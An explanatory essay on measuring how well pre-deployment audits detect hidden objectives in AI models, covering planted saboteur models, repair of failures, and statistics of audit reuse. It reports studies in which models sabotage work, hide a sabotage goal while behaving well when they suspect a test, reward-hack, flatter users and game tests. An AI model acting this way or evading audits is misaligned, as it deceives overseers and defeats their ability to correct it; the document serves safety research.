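Sometimes the agent hardly used its tools. It never tried plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why adding a helper model to generate the inputs made such a difference. Other tools distracted it. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to misbehaviour they did not show, and the agent followed these false leads. It also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For the model that wrote code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about input and output formats in programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

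A company therefore can't work out the detection power of its audit from tests of the individual tools. It has to test the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions were benign. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models.

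The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A release rule based on average scores alone would have missed two models that had stated their intention to sabotage the company.

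In one published conversation, a saboteur model refused an unauthorised request after considering whether the situation was a test. An auditor who saw only the reply would have thought the model behaved well, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

Labelling the five models by coin flip would get them all right about once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The sample is still too small to give precise rates. Catching all three saboteur models is consistent with a detection rate as low as 29%, and clearing both benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The researcher also found warning signs in the benign models that a real audit would have followed up.

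The benign models in the exercise misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would be in a real audit. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would catch a current model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

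### Planted and natural objectives

The main objection to all these measurements is that planted objectives may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Bertolino and Strigini raised the same objection to planting faults in software. They thought planted faults might resemble real ones in small procedures, but not in large systems, where many failures come from subtle interactions between parts.

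Good evidence suggests that some planted objectives are too easy to find. When Anthropic's researchers gave their model an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs contained information about the reward models' supposed errors. An auditor who generated 100 such outputs would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one that did. The researchers describe this as an artifact of how they trained the model, and expect the rate would have been close to zero if they had mixed the documents about these errors into its original training.

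In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the training method affects detection. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They made the quirk about equally frequent within each group of models, then tried to detect it from the models' internal activity. Success varied widely between training methods. The quirks were often harder to detect when they were built into an earlier stage of training instead of added at the end, and much harder in new models trained on a quirky model's outputs. If natural objectives are more like these harder cases, the usual tests overestimate how well tools for reading a model's internal activity work.

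Planting an objective can also make it harder to find, because the process can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no explanation, so the auditor lacked evidence that a less damaged model might have provided.

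Wang and colleagues also had an AI auditor investigate 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among those with a gender bias, the models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. Both correlations were moderate (0.49 and −0.40). Because the effects were in opposite directions, an auditor can't allow for unrealistic training just by adjusting a measured detection power up or down.

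Researchers can respond by planting objectives in several ways and reporting the results separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They can also use problems that arose naturally. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests testing whether an auditing agent can discover that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tasks, or that a since-withdrawn version of GPT-4o flattered its users. This avoids artificial training but biases the test towards problems people have already noticed, and they may have missed subtler ones. An AI auditor may also have read about the known problems.

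For now, low audit scores are easier to interpret than high ones. An audit that misses models which flatter every user probably has little chance of finding a subtle objective, but catching those models doesn't show that an audit would find one.

### Calibrating an audit

To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 75% of a certain kind of hidden objective, auditors need to find all of 11 planted examples. To show that it catches at least 90%, they need to find all of 29. These should be 29 different objectives, because repeated runs on one model mostly show how easy that model is to audit. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, auditors also need to test 29 clean models without a false alarm.

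This would take a lot of work with elaborate models. In the discussion below the post, Marks estimates that the model for Anthropic's auditing game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3. At that rate, one person would need roughly four to seven years to build 29. Automated training like that used for AuditBench presumably takes much less work per model, but it produces simpler behaviours.

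Auditors could also plant the same defect at several strengths to find the weakest version their audit detects. If the audit uses 300 random scenarios and a perfect judge, they can calculate this from the formula for a clean record. No such formula exists for an investigation by a person or an AI agent, so they would have to measure the weakest detectable version directly.

### Auditing as a score to raise

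Marks would like researchers to measure how often auditing agents succeed on a standard set of test models, and to try to raise that score. Other areas of machine learning have agreed measures of progress, but alignment researchers often can't tell whether a project is succeeding and rely on the judgment of a few prominent people. A shared score would let a newcomer show that a tool works.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that major scientific advances come from new ways of understanding a problem, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. He also argued that a bad metric is worse than none. Marks agreed with the second point but replied that Ngo had not shown this metric to be bad.

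Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, gave a more specific reason for doubt. Current models are poor at concealing their aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by provoking the models, and Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the most worrying future systems. A tool could therefore score well on today's models and fail on those systems. This is a more serious problem than Ngo's for a company deciding how much to trust a pass, because it affects detection power as well as the direction of research.

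Fabien Roger, also commenting on the proposal, thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good test models. Roger expected a given tool to find a particular planted behaviour almost always or almost never, so that raising an average success rate from 50% to 60% would matter less than solving a case that no existing tool can solve. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words revealed it in 14. Other results were less clear-cut. Across the four models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, Petri's reports raised successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64.

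Raising the score by adjusting tools to the test models makes it a less reliable measure of detection power. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, and Marks says Anthropic had to use a single model both to develop its earlier auditing agents and to test them. To find out how well an audit would detect an unfamiliar objective, a developer needs to test it on planted objectives that its builders have never seen.

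## What fixing failed tests does to the evidence

An audit can have high detection power on the day it fails a system and almost none after the developer has acted on the result. Suppose the coding agent tampers in several of its 300 scenarios. The company could respond in three ways:

- discard the agent and build another one;
- change the training in a general way, for example by removing sloppy code from the training data, without using the failed scenarios;
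- train the agent on the failed scenarios until it stops tampering in them.

Each of these can end in a clean audit, but the result doesn't mean the same thing in each case. We can't tell from OpenAI's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra which of them, if any, led to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Selecting with a test or training on it

A thought experiment that alignment researchers have debated since March 2025 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 10% of the systems a developer might build are aligned, meaning they have the intended objective. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

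If the developer keeps building new candidates until one passes, Bayes' rule applies directly. Of every 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developer has to build five or six on average.

Now suppose the developer builds one candidate and trains it to pass. The thought experiment assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a small change in parameters can make any misaligned system that fails pass while remaining misaligned. Training will probably find that change before it finds a new objective. The candidate therefore ends up passing whether or not it started out aligned, and the chance that it is aligned stays at 10%.

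The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about what training does. Of the 1,000 candidates, 810 are misaligned and fail. If training gave 400 of them the intended objective and taught the other 410 only to pass, 500 of the 1,000 would be aligned, the same share as with selection. So training on the test does as well as selection if about half of the repairs are genuine. The test can't measure how many are genuine, because every repaired system passes it.

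### Objections to the thought experiment

Selection helps much less if aligned systems are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The candidates also have to be independent. In practice one team builds them with similar methods, so they may well all be aligned or all misaligned. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every candidate is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. If the first candidate passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the failure is evidence that the whole approach doesn't work. A developer who keeps testing new candidates until one passes will eventually get a pass in either case,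 so across all such developers the probability that the passing candidate is aligned is 10%, no better than with training on the test. An outsider therefore can't interpret a pass without knowing how many candidates the developer rejected.

Another objection is that developers have no untouched system to select from, because they already train on human ratings, examples of good conduct and rules about honesty, all imperfect proxies for alignment. Training on the test as well may do some good, because the choice of training method affects both the prior odds that a system is aligned and the likelihood ratio of the test. With the test held back, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so a system that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test might lower the likelihood ratio to 1, but it might also produce more aligned systems. It would be the better choice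 if it raised their share from 10% to 60%, but not if the share rose only to 30%. A developer who can afford only one training run, and will release the result whatever the test shows, gains nothing from holding the test back and might as well train on it.

Holding tests back makes sense only if the developer is willing to act on the results. A developer with several tests can train on some and reserve the others, provided the reserved ones measure something the system could have learned to fake on the tests used for training.

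### Fifty failure regions

Repair can leave a gap between the audit result and the failure rate even when no system is hiding anything. Suppose the coding agent tampers in 50 separate kinds of situation, each of which makes up 0.1% of customers' tasks. Its failure rate is 5%. A random audit of 300 tasks produces about 15 failures, which fall in about 13 of the 50 regions:

50 × (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) ≈ 13.

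The company repairs all 13 completely, so that the agent never tampers in those situations again. Then it repeats the audit on the same 300 tasks and finds no failures. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%, but 37 regions remain and the true rate is 3.7%. (The Good-Turing estimate predicts this from the first audit, since about 11 of the regions appear exactly once and 11/300 is 3.7%.)

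The rule of three fails here because it assumes that the test cases were drawn at random, independently of the system being tested. That was true for the original agent, but the agent was then repaired using the same 300 tasks, so it would pass them whatever its failure rate on other tasks.

The repairs might also be narrower or broader than this. If the agent learned only to behave in the exact tasks it had failed, the failure rate would stay near 5%. If the lesson carried over to half of the regions that the audit missed, the rate would be about 1.9%. The repaired agent passes the original audit in all three cases. In a fresh audit of 300 tasks that played no part in building, repairing or selecting the agent, it would fail about 15 tasks with the narrowest repair, 11 with the intermediate one and 6 with the broadest. Any of these counts is enough to reject the 1% claim, but telling 11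 from 15 reliably would take a larger sample.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, compare testing methods by the reliability of the program after its developers have eliminated every failure the tests found. By that measure, the audit did useful work, since it removed a quarter of the agent's failures. Further rounds would remove more, as long as each uses 300 new tasks:

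| Rounds of audit and complete repair | Average failure rate | Chance that a fresh audit of 300 is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | almost none |
| 1 | 3.7% | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 47% |

The agent meets the 1% requirement after about six rounds, but it will usually need several more to demonstrate this with a clean audit.

Some repair loops accept a fix only if it passes a fresh check. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small component to classifiers that block harmful conversations with a language model. The component estimates when the classifier's verdict is wrong and corrects it. When the conversations change and trigger an alarm, the loop collects new labelled examples and retrains the component. It accepts the update only if, on separate examples not used in training, the component does nearly as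 well as it did before the conversations changed. If no update passes within a fixed labelling budget, the loop stops and flags the classifier itself for retraining.

In 100 simulated episodes, the loop found an acceptable repair within the budget 79 times, and 87 times when only the supply of data limited the labelling. The other episodes matter as much for the evidence, because the loop reported that its repairs had not worked. Some of those repairs would presumably have looked fine if the loop had checked them on the training examples.

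### Starting again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that throwing away all earlier results and starting again after a repair can be too lenient, even though it seems cautious when the repair makes the old audit unusable as a test.

Their problem came from a nuclear reactor whose software had to shut it down safely in an emergency. The software could fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning situations that call for a shutdown. It would pass if it handled about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure, which would give 99% confidence that it met the requirement. If it failed, the engineers would have to fix the fault, and the proposal was then to treat the software as completely new and repeat the same test.

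This ignores what the failure revealed. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the software is poor, perhaps because its developers were careless or the problem is hard, and fixing one fault doesn't remove that suspicion. The proposal also lets developers repeat the test until the software passes by luck.

Littlewood and Wright's alternative starts from a uniform prior over failure rates and keeps a running total of demands and failures. After each failure, it calculates how many more demands the repaired system must handle without failing. They worked this out for two versions of the requirement. The first is 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and the second is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. If no failure occurs, both versions require the same number of test demands.

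| Failures so far | Total demands needed to bound the failure rate | Total demands needed to predict the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first requirement, if the system fails on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to handle another 5,635 demands, well over the 4,602 of a fresh start. The two numbers are equal if the failure comes on demand 2,033. If it comes later, the earlier successes outweigh the failure and the repaired system has to handle fewer demands than in a fresh start, down to 2,033 if the failure comes on demand 4,602.

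The second requirement is always stricter after a failure. Even a failure on demand 4,602 leads to a new test of 4,627 demands. With a uniform prior, one failure roughly doubles the expected failure rate, and it takes about twice as many demands to bring that rate back down. Littlewood and Wright prefer this requirement because people who rely on a safety system want to know how likely it is to work over some period. A bound on the failure rate doesn't give them that probability, since it leaves open how bad the system is in the 1% of cases where the bound is wrong.

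To show with 95% confidence that the coding agent's failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 scenarios with no failures or 473 with one. If the agent tampers in scenario 50, they need 423 more clean scenarios after the repair, and if it tampers in scenario 280, they need 193 more.

### How much credit a repair deserves

Littlewood and Wright's rule treats the system after a fix as exactly as reliable as it was before. Their reason is that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The limited evidence suggests that the contributions of single faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be tiny.

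Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that in another respect the rule isn't cautious enough. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that fault might do. The regulator wanted to start again because of this worry. Littlewood and Wright thought it would be hard to model and left it for later work.

An auditor can guard against both problems by requiring whichever number is larger. If the coding agent fails in scenario 50, the rule's 423 scenarios apply. If it fails in scenario 280, the repaired version still has to pass 299 new ones.

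Under this rule, repeated checking also gives an agent more chances to pass by luck. If the repairs did nothing, an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass with three failures or fewer about 11% of the time. An auditor who wants to keep false passes to 5% therefore still has to divide that 5% among the attempts.

Bad fixes are a more serious worry for trained models than for reactor software. An engineer who corrects a line of code can often show which other functions depend on it, whereas retraining changes parameters that all of a model's behaviour shares. Repairs that don't involve retraining matter too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the system prompt, filters, retrieval and routing between models, as well as the model's weights, as part of the configuration that a reliability assessment covers. It recommends that a reliability claim name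 the versions it applies to and the changes that would call for a new assessment.

Some of the earlier evidence can still be useful after a repair. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how the failure history of an old system can support claims about its replacement. The assessor mainly needs confidence that the new system is no worse. Suppose the coding agent's audit also looked for leaked passwords and found none, so that the company is 95% sure the old version leaks them in fewer than 1% of tasks. If it is 90% sure that the repair for tampering didn't make leaks more common, it can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the same limit. The 90% is difficult to justify, and a small new audit for leaks may be easier.

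### Reliability growth models

Reliability growth models, unlike Littlewood and Wright's rule, do give credit for repairs. One of the simplest assumes that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. The fifty-region example fits this assumption perfectly. With each region repaired as soon as it appears, the expected rate after n random tasks is

5% × 0.999ⁿ,

which falls below 1% after about 1,600 tasks.

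The prediction can be far too low if the regions differ in size. Suppose the 5% consists of ten regions that each cover 0.4% of tasks and a hundred that each cover 0.01%. Testing finds the large regions quickly, and after 300 tasks the rate has fallen to about 2.2%. The simple model, fitted to this drop, would predict a rate of about 0.001% after 3,000 tasks. The true rate would be about 0.7%, because by then the large regions have been fixed and most of the small ones remain.

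More elaborate models allow for faults of different sizes, but researchers had proposed at least 18 models by 1987, and there is still too little failure data to show which predicts best. Growth models also assume that testers draw cases from the same distribution throughout. In an oversight loop, the failure count can fall just because testers have moved to easier cases or returned to ones they already fixed.

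A growth curve is still useful for planning. A company that expects to need 1,600 tasks can budget for them, then draw a fresh sample at the end to check the forecast.

### Repairs that leave the failure in place

In recent experiments, some repairs to language models worked on the usual tests but failed in other situations. Models trained to write insecure code were already known to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by giving dangerous advice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in this way and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

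After the full repair, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the original training on code, it gave misaligned answers to the same questions about ten times as often, in 0.41% of cases. The original GPT-4o gave none. At those rates, an auditor who asked 300 questions with the formatting request would have a 71% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, compared with about 12% without it.

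The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with good examples from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% with the coding prompt.

These repairs reduced misbehaviour, including in the coding context, so a developer would be right to use them. But they reduced it most in the situations that standard tests cover. An auditor who knows what the bad training data looked like can imitate it in the tests. Developers often won't know what it looked like, because they didn't add the bad examples deliberately.

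A repair can make the targeted problem worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on examples of good behaviour in one area, such as privacy, increased bad behaviour on the matching evaluation in all four models tested. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of bad behaviour on the privacy evaluation reached 31.2% after privacy training. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

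A fresh audit that checks only the repaired behaviour can also miss side effects. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of a method that trains a model to respond similarly to related inputs. On 108 models with planted misbehaviour, the method generally suppressed reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended) but amplified sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A company that used it to stop tampering might end up with an agent that agrees too readily when a customer wrongly insists that the code is finished. The audit therefore has to cover both the repaired behaviour and the behaviours nobody meant to change.

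### Repairs that carry over to new tests

The best evidence that repairs can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents did the repairs. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the results.

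An agent saw how its method scored on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions. It was therefore changing the training in a general way, not training on failed cases. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

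Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements held elsewhere. On a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, which generates its own scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns, the models showed less of the targeted behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are the cleaner test because Chen and colleagues did not use them to choose anything, whereas they used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further.

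Side effects were harder to rule out. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as preserving general capability, while the retitled version says "largely preserving". The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten still passed the capability check because its 200 test prompts were too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

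### How different the held-out tests were

A repair that passes a held-out test has generalised at least as far as that test differs from the ones used for the repair. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that measure the same mechanism in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as separate mechanisms, and a fix for one didn't have to work for the other. Some of the differences were small:

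| Failure | Tests used for the repair | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and a second benchmark | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | Three privacy benchmarks | Questions on a different regulation from one of the three |
| Hallucination | Checking claims against a source | Checking summaries for consistency, from a new dataset |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Short text tasks and a game about extracting passwords | An agent using tools |

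The Petri conversations also targeted the same mechanisms, so the results are evidence that the repairs work on new examples of a known problem. They provide little evidence about problems nobody thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures among the main obstacles to this kind of automation.

One of their experiments shows how much a single held-out test can mislead. Agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve. The winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out test with tools, but only 2% and −12% on the two benchmarks that the full study would have included. Three similar experiments on jailbreaks found almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks, and many of the highest-scoring methods had simply taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Using a broad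 range of tests for repair seems to have mattered a great deal.

Further repair may also stop helping before the score stops improving. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no repair | 7.5 | 8.7 |
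| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came in the lower half of the ranking. Above the middle, methods kept scoring better on the benchmarks but did little or no better in the audit. With only four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. The weakest method for repairing deception left the model worse than no repair, even though its benchmark score had gone up.

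In another test of the approach, on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and achieved 65% of the possible improvement across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65% comes from the same audit that guided the repair.

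## How many retries one audit set can bear

Writing and judging new scenarios after every repair is expensive, so developers often judge successive versions on the same audit set. This reuse can mislead even if nobody trains on the cases. Suppose the people who build the coding agent never see the 300 scenarios and submit up to 20 versions, one after another, until one passes. Each version tampers in a different 1% of customers' tasks. The chance that at least one version passes is about 64%, compared with 4.9% for a single version.

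The problem gets worse when results influence what the developers build next. Adaptive overfitting occurs when a system does better on a test set than on new cases because its developers responded to earlier results on that set. The second version is no longer independent of the 300 scenarios, so the ordinary bound from a clean record doesn't apply to it, just as it didn't apply to the repaired agent. An e-process doesn't solve this, because its bets are fair only on cases that haven't influenced the system.

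### Fitting a test from its scores

Developers can fit a test set without seeing the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on online competitions in which teams submit answers and see only a score. Suppose the score depends on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 1,000 lists of random answers. About half of the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The team keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines their small advantages, so it would get about 61% of the 4,000 questions right, but only 50% of any other questions.

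Blum and Hardt proved that k submissions on n questions can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Few developers would deliberately inflate their own audit score this way, but a long series of small changes, each kept because it raised the score, can have a similar effect.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Adaptive overfitting needs information about the test set, so one remedy is to release less of it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout", a holdout being a set of cases that developers keep out of training. In their main method, Thresholdout, the developers submit each version to a program that has access to the holdout:

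1. The program compares the version's average score on the training cases with its average score on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the program returns the training score, which the developers already knew.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

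Because the noise keeps any single case from having much effect on the answers, the developers can ask an enormous number of questions, provided that only a limited number of them expose a difference between training and holdout. The protection is weak for small sets. By the paper's formulas, guaranteeing with about 90% confidence that a score on 300 cases is within 10 percentage points of the true value requires noise of about 7 points, even if only one question is allowed to expose such a difference. That much noise would hide a tampering rate of 1%.

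In Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy, the Ladder, a competition organiser announces a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows about 100 new scores, however many versions people submit. The worst-case error therefore grows only with a power of the logarithm of k. In simulations of the voting attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values, while an ordinary leaderboard's became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

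*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder also has a vulnerability that leads to severe leaderboard overfitting when the sample is small. This is a concern for audits with a few hundred cases.

### Twenty versions on 300 cases

Both papers rely on a counting argument that also gives the price of a retry. Developers can respond only to what they learn. If the results released so far could have taken only a few forms, the audit set could have led them to only a few different versions. Each of those versions is fixed before the auditor draws the cases, so the ordinary formula applies to it. Let M be the number of versions that the developers might submit, counted over all rounds and all possible results. The chance that any version with a failure rate of p or more passes 300 cases is at most

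M × (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of whichever version passes:

p = 1 − (0.05/M)^(1/300), which is about ln(M/0.05)/300 when p is small.

Suppose the developers may submit up to 20 versions, learn only whether each one passed, and stop at the first pass. Before the first audit, they could list the version they would submit first, the one they would submit after one failure, and so on. The list has 20 entries, so M is 20, and the bound is ln(400)/300, or about 2%, compared with 1% for a single version.

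Now suppose the developers also learn how many scenarios each version failed. Every failed audit can return any number from 1 to 300, and they might respond differently to each. By the twentieth version there are 300¹⁹ possible histories, and the bound rises to 31%.

| What the developers learn after each failed audit | Versions they might submit | 95% bound after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the version failed | 20 | 2.0% |
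| Also whether it failed fewer scenarios than any earlier version | About 520,000 | 5.2% |
| The number of scenarios it failed | About 10⁴⁷ | 31% |
| The scenarios themselves, which they train on | No useful limit | None |

The 31% is a worst case that allows for developers who respond to every sequence of counts in the most misleading way. Real developers don't do that, so the true failure rate would probably be far lower, but the audit could no longer prove it. Training on the scenarios removes the bound altogether, as in the example of the 50 failure regions.

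When the only feedback is pass or fail, each retry weakens the bound only slightly. Doubling the number of versions adds about 0.23 percentage points, so the bound would be 3.3% even with 1,000 versions. To keep the bound at 1% with 20 versions, the auditor needs 597 scenarios instead of 299. Drawing a fresh set for each version and dividing the 5% equally among the versions would also take 597 scenarios per version, or nearly 12,000 in total.

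The drawback of this saving is that developers who learn only that a version failed don't know what to repair, and need other scenarios to find out. A company could use 300 scenarios openly to find and fix tampering, and keep another 597 sealed for the verdict. Versions the company abandoned also count towards the 20. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that enough repeated attempts can also get past a safety screen.

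### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same counting to AI agents that improve themselves. In each round, a language model proposes several modified versions of a system. The loop compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks and may promote one of them to replace it. A promotion is false if the new version is no better on the whole population of tasks. Sun and colleagues distinguish three sources of false promotions:

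- Selection within a round: the candidate with the best score is likely to have been lucky.
- Repeated testing: over many rounds, some test will eventually give a wrong answer.
- Adaptive dependence: later candidates respond to earlier results on the same tasks.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used fresh tasks. Standard corrections for multiple tests handle both, but not adaptive dependence. The method REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) covers all three.

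Under REUSE, the model that proposes changes receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, with no scores or results on individual tasks. It may use separate development data freely. REUSE counts a candidate's wins among the tasks on which the candidate and the current version had different outcomes. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least as many heads as the candidate had wins when tossing a fair coin once for each of these tasks.

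REUSE then divides an overall error limit α among all the comparisons that could arise. Suppose that p promotions have occurred before round t, with K candidates in each round. Those promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. Each comparison gets a share of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) spread the limit over rounds and numbers of promotions. C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ accounts for the possible histories, and the last factor of K accounts for the candidates in the current round. The shares for all rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most α. So with α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. REUSE uses part of each share to calculate a lower bound on the size of the improvement, and the sum of these bounds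 is a certified minimum for the total progress.

The required evidence rises quickly. With α at 5%, eight candidates a round and half of each share allocated to the coin-toss test, a candidate in round 1 has to win at least 11 tasks without losing any. A candidate in round 100, after three promotions, has to win at least 53. A coding agent that goes from 15 failures to 3 in the same 300 scenarios, with no new failures, has 12 wins and no losses. That would be enough in round 1 but 41 wins short in round 100.

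### False promotions in a live loop

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small machine-learning task, predicting whether land has a certain type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program. Each method ran 30 times with different random seeds, on a reused set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Another 50,000 examples, which no method could access, showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives results for the 2,000-example set.

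| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement (percentage points) | Overstatement on the reused set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best scorer if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Search with a population of good versions ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
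| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE made no false promotions, whereas as many as 20.7% of promotions under the Elite rule were false. But REUSE made only about 96 promotions in these runs, so by the rule of three, this result alone is consistent with a false promotion rate of up to about 3%. The theorem is the better reason to trust REUSE, provided its assumptions hold.

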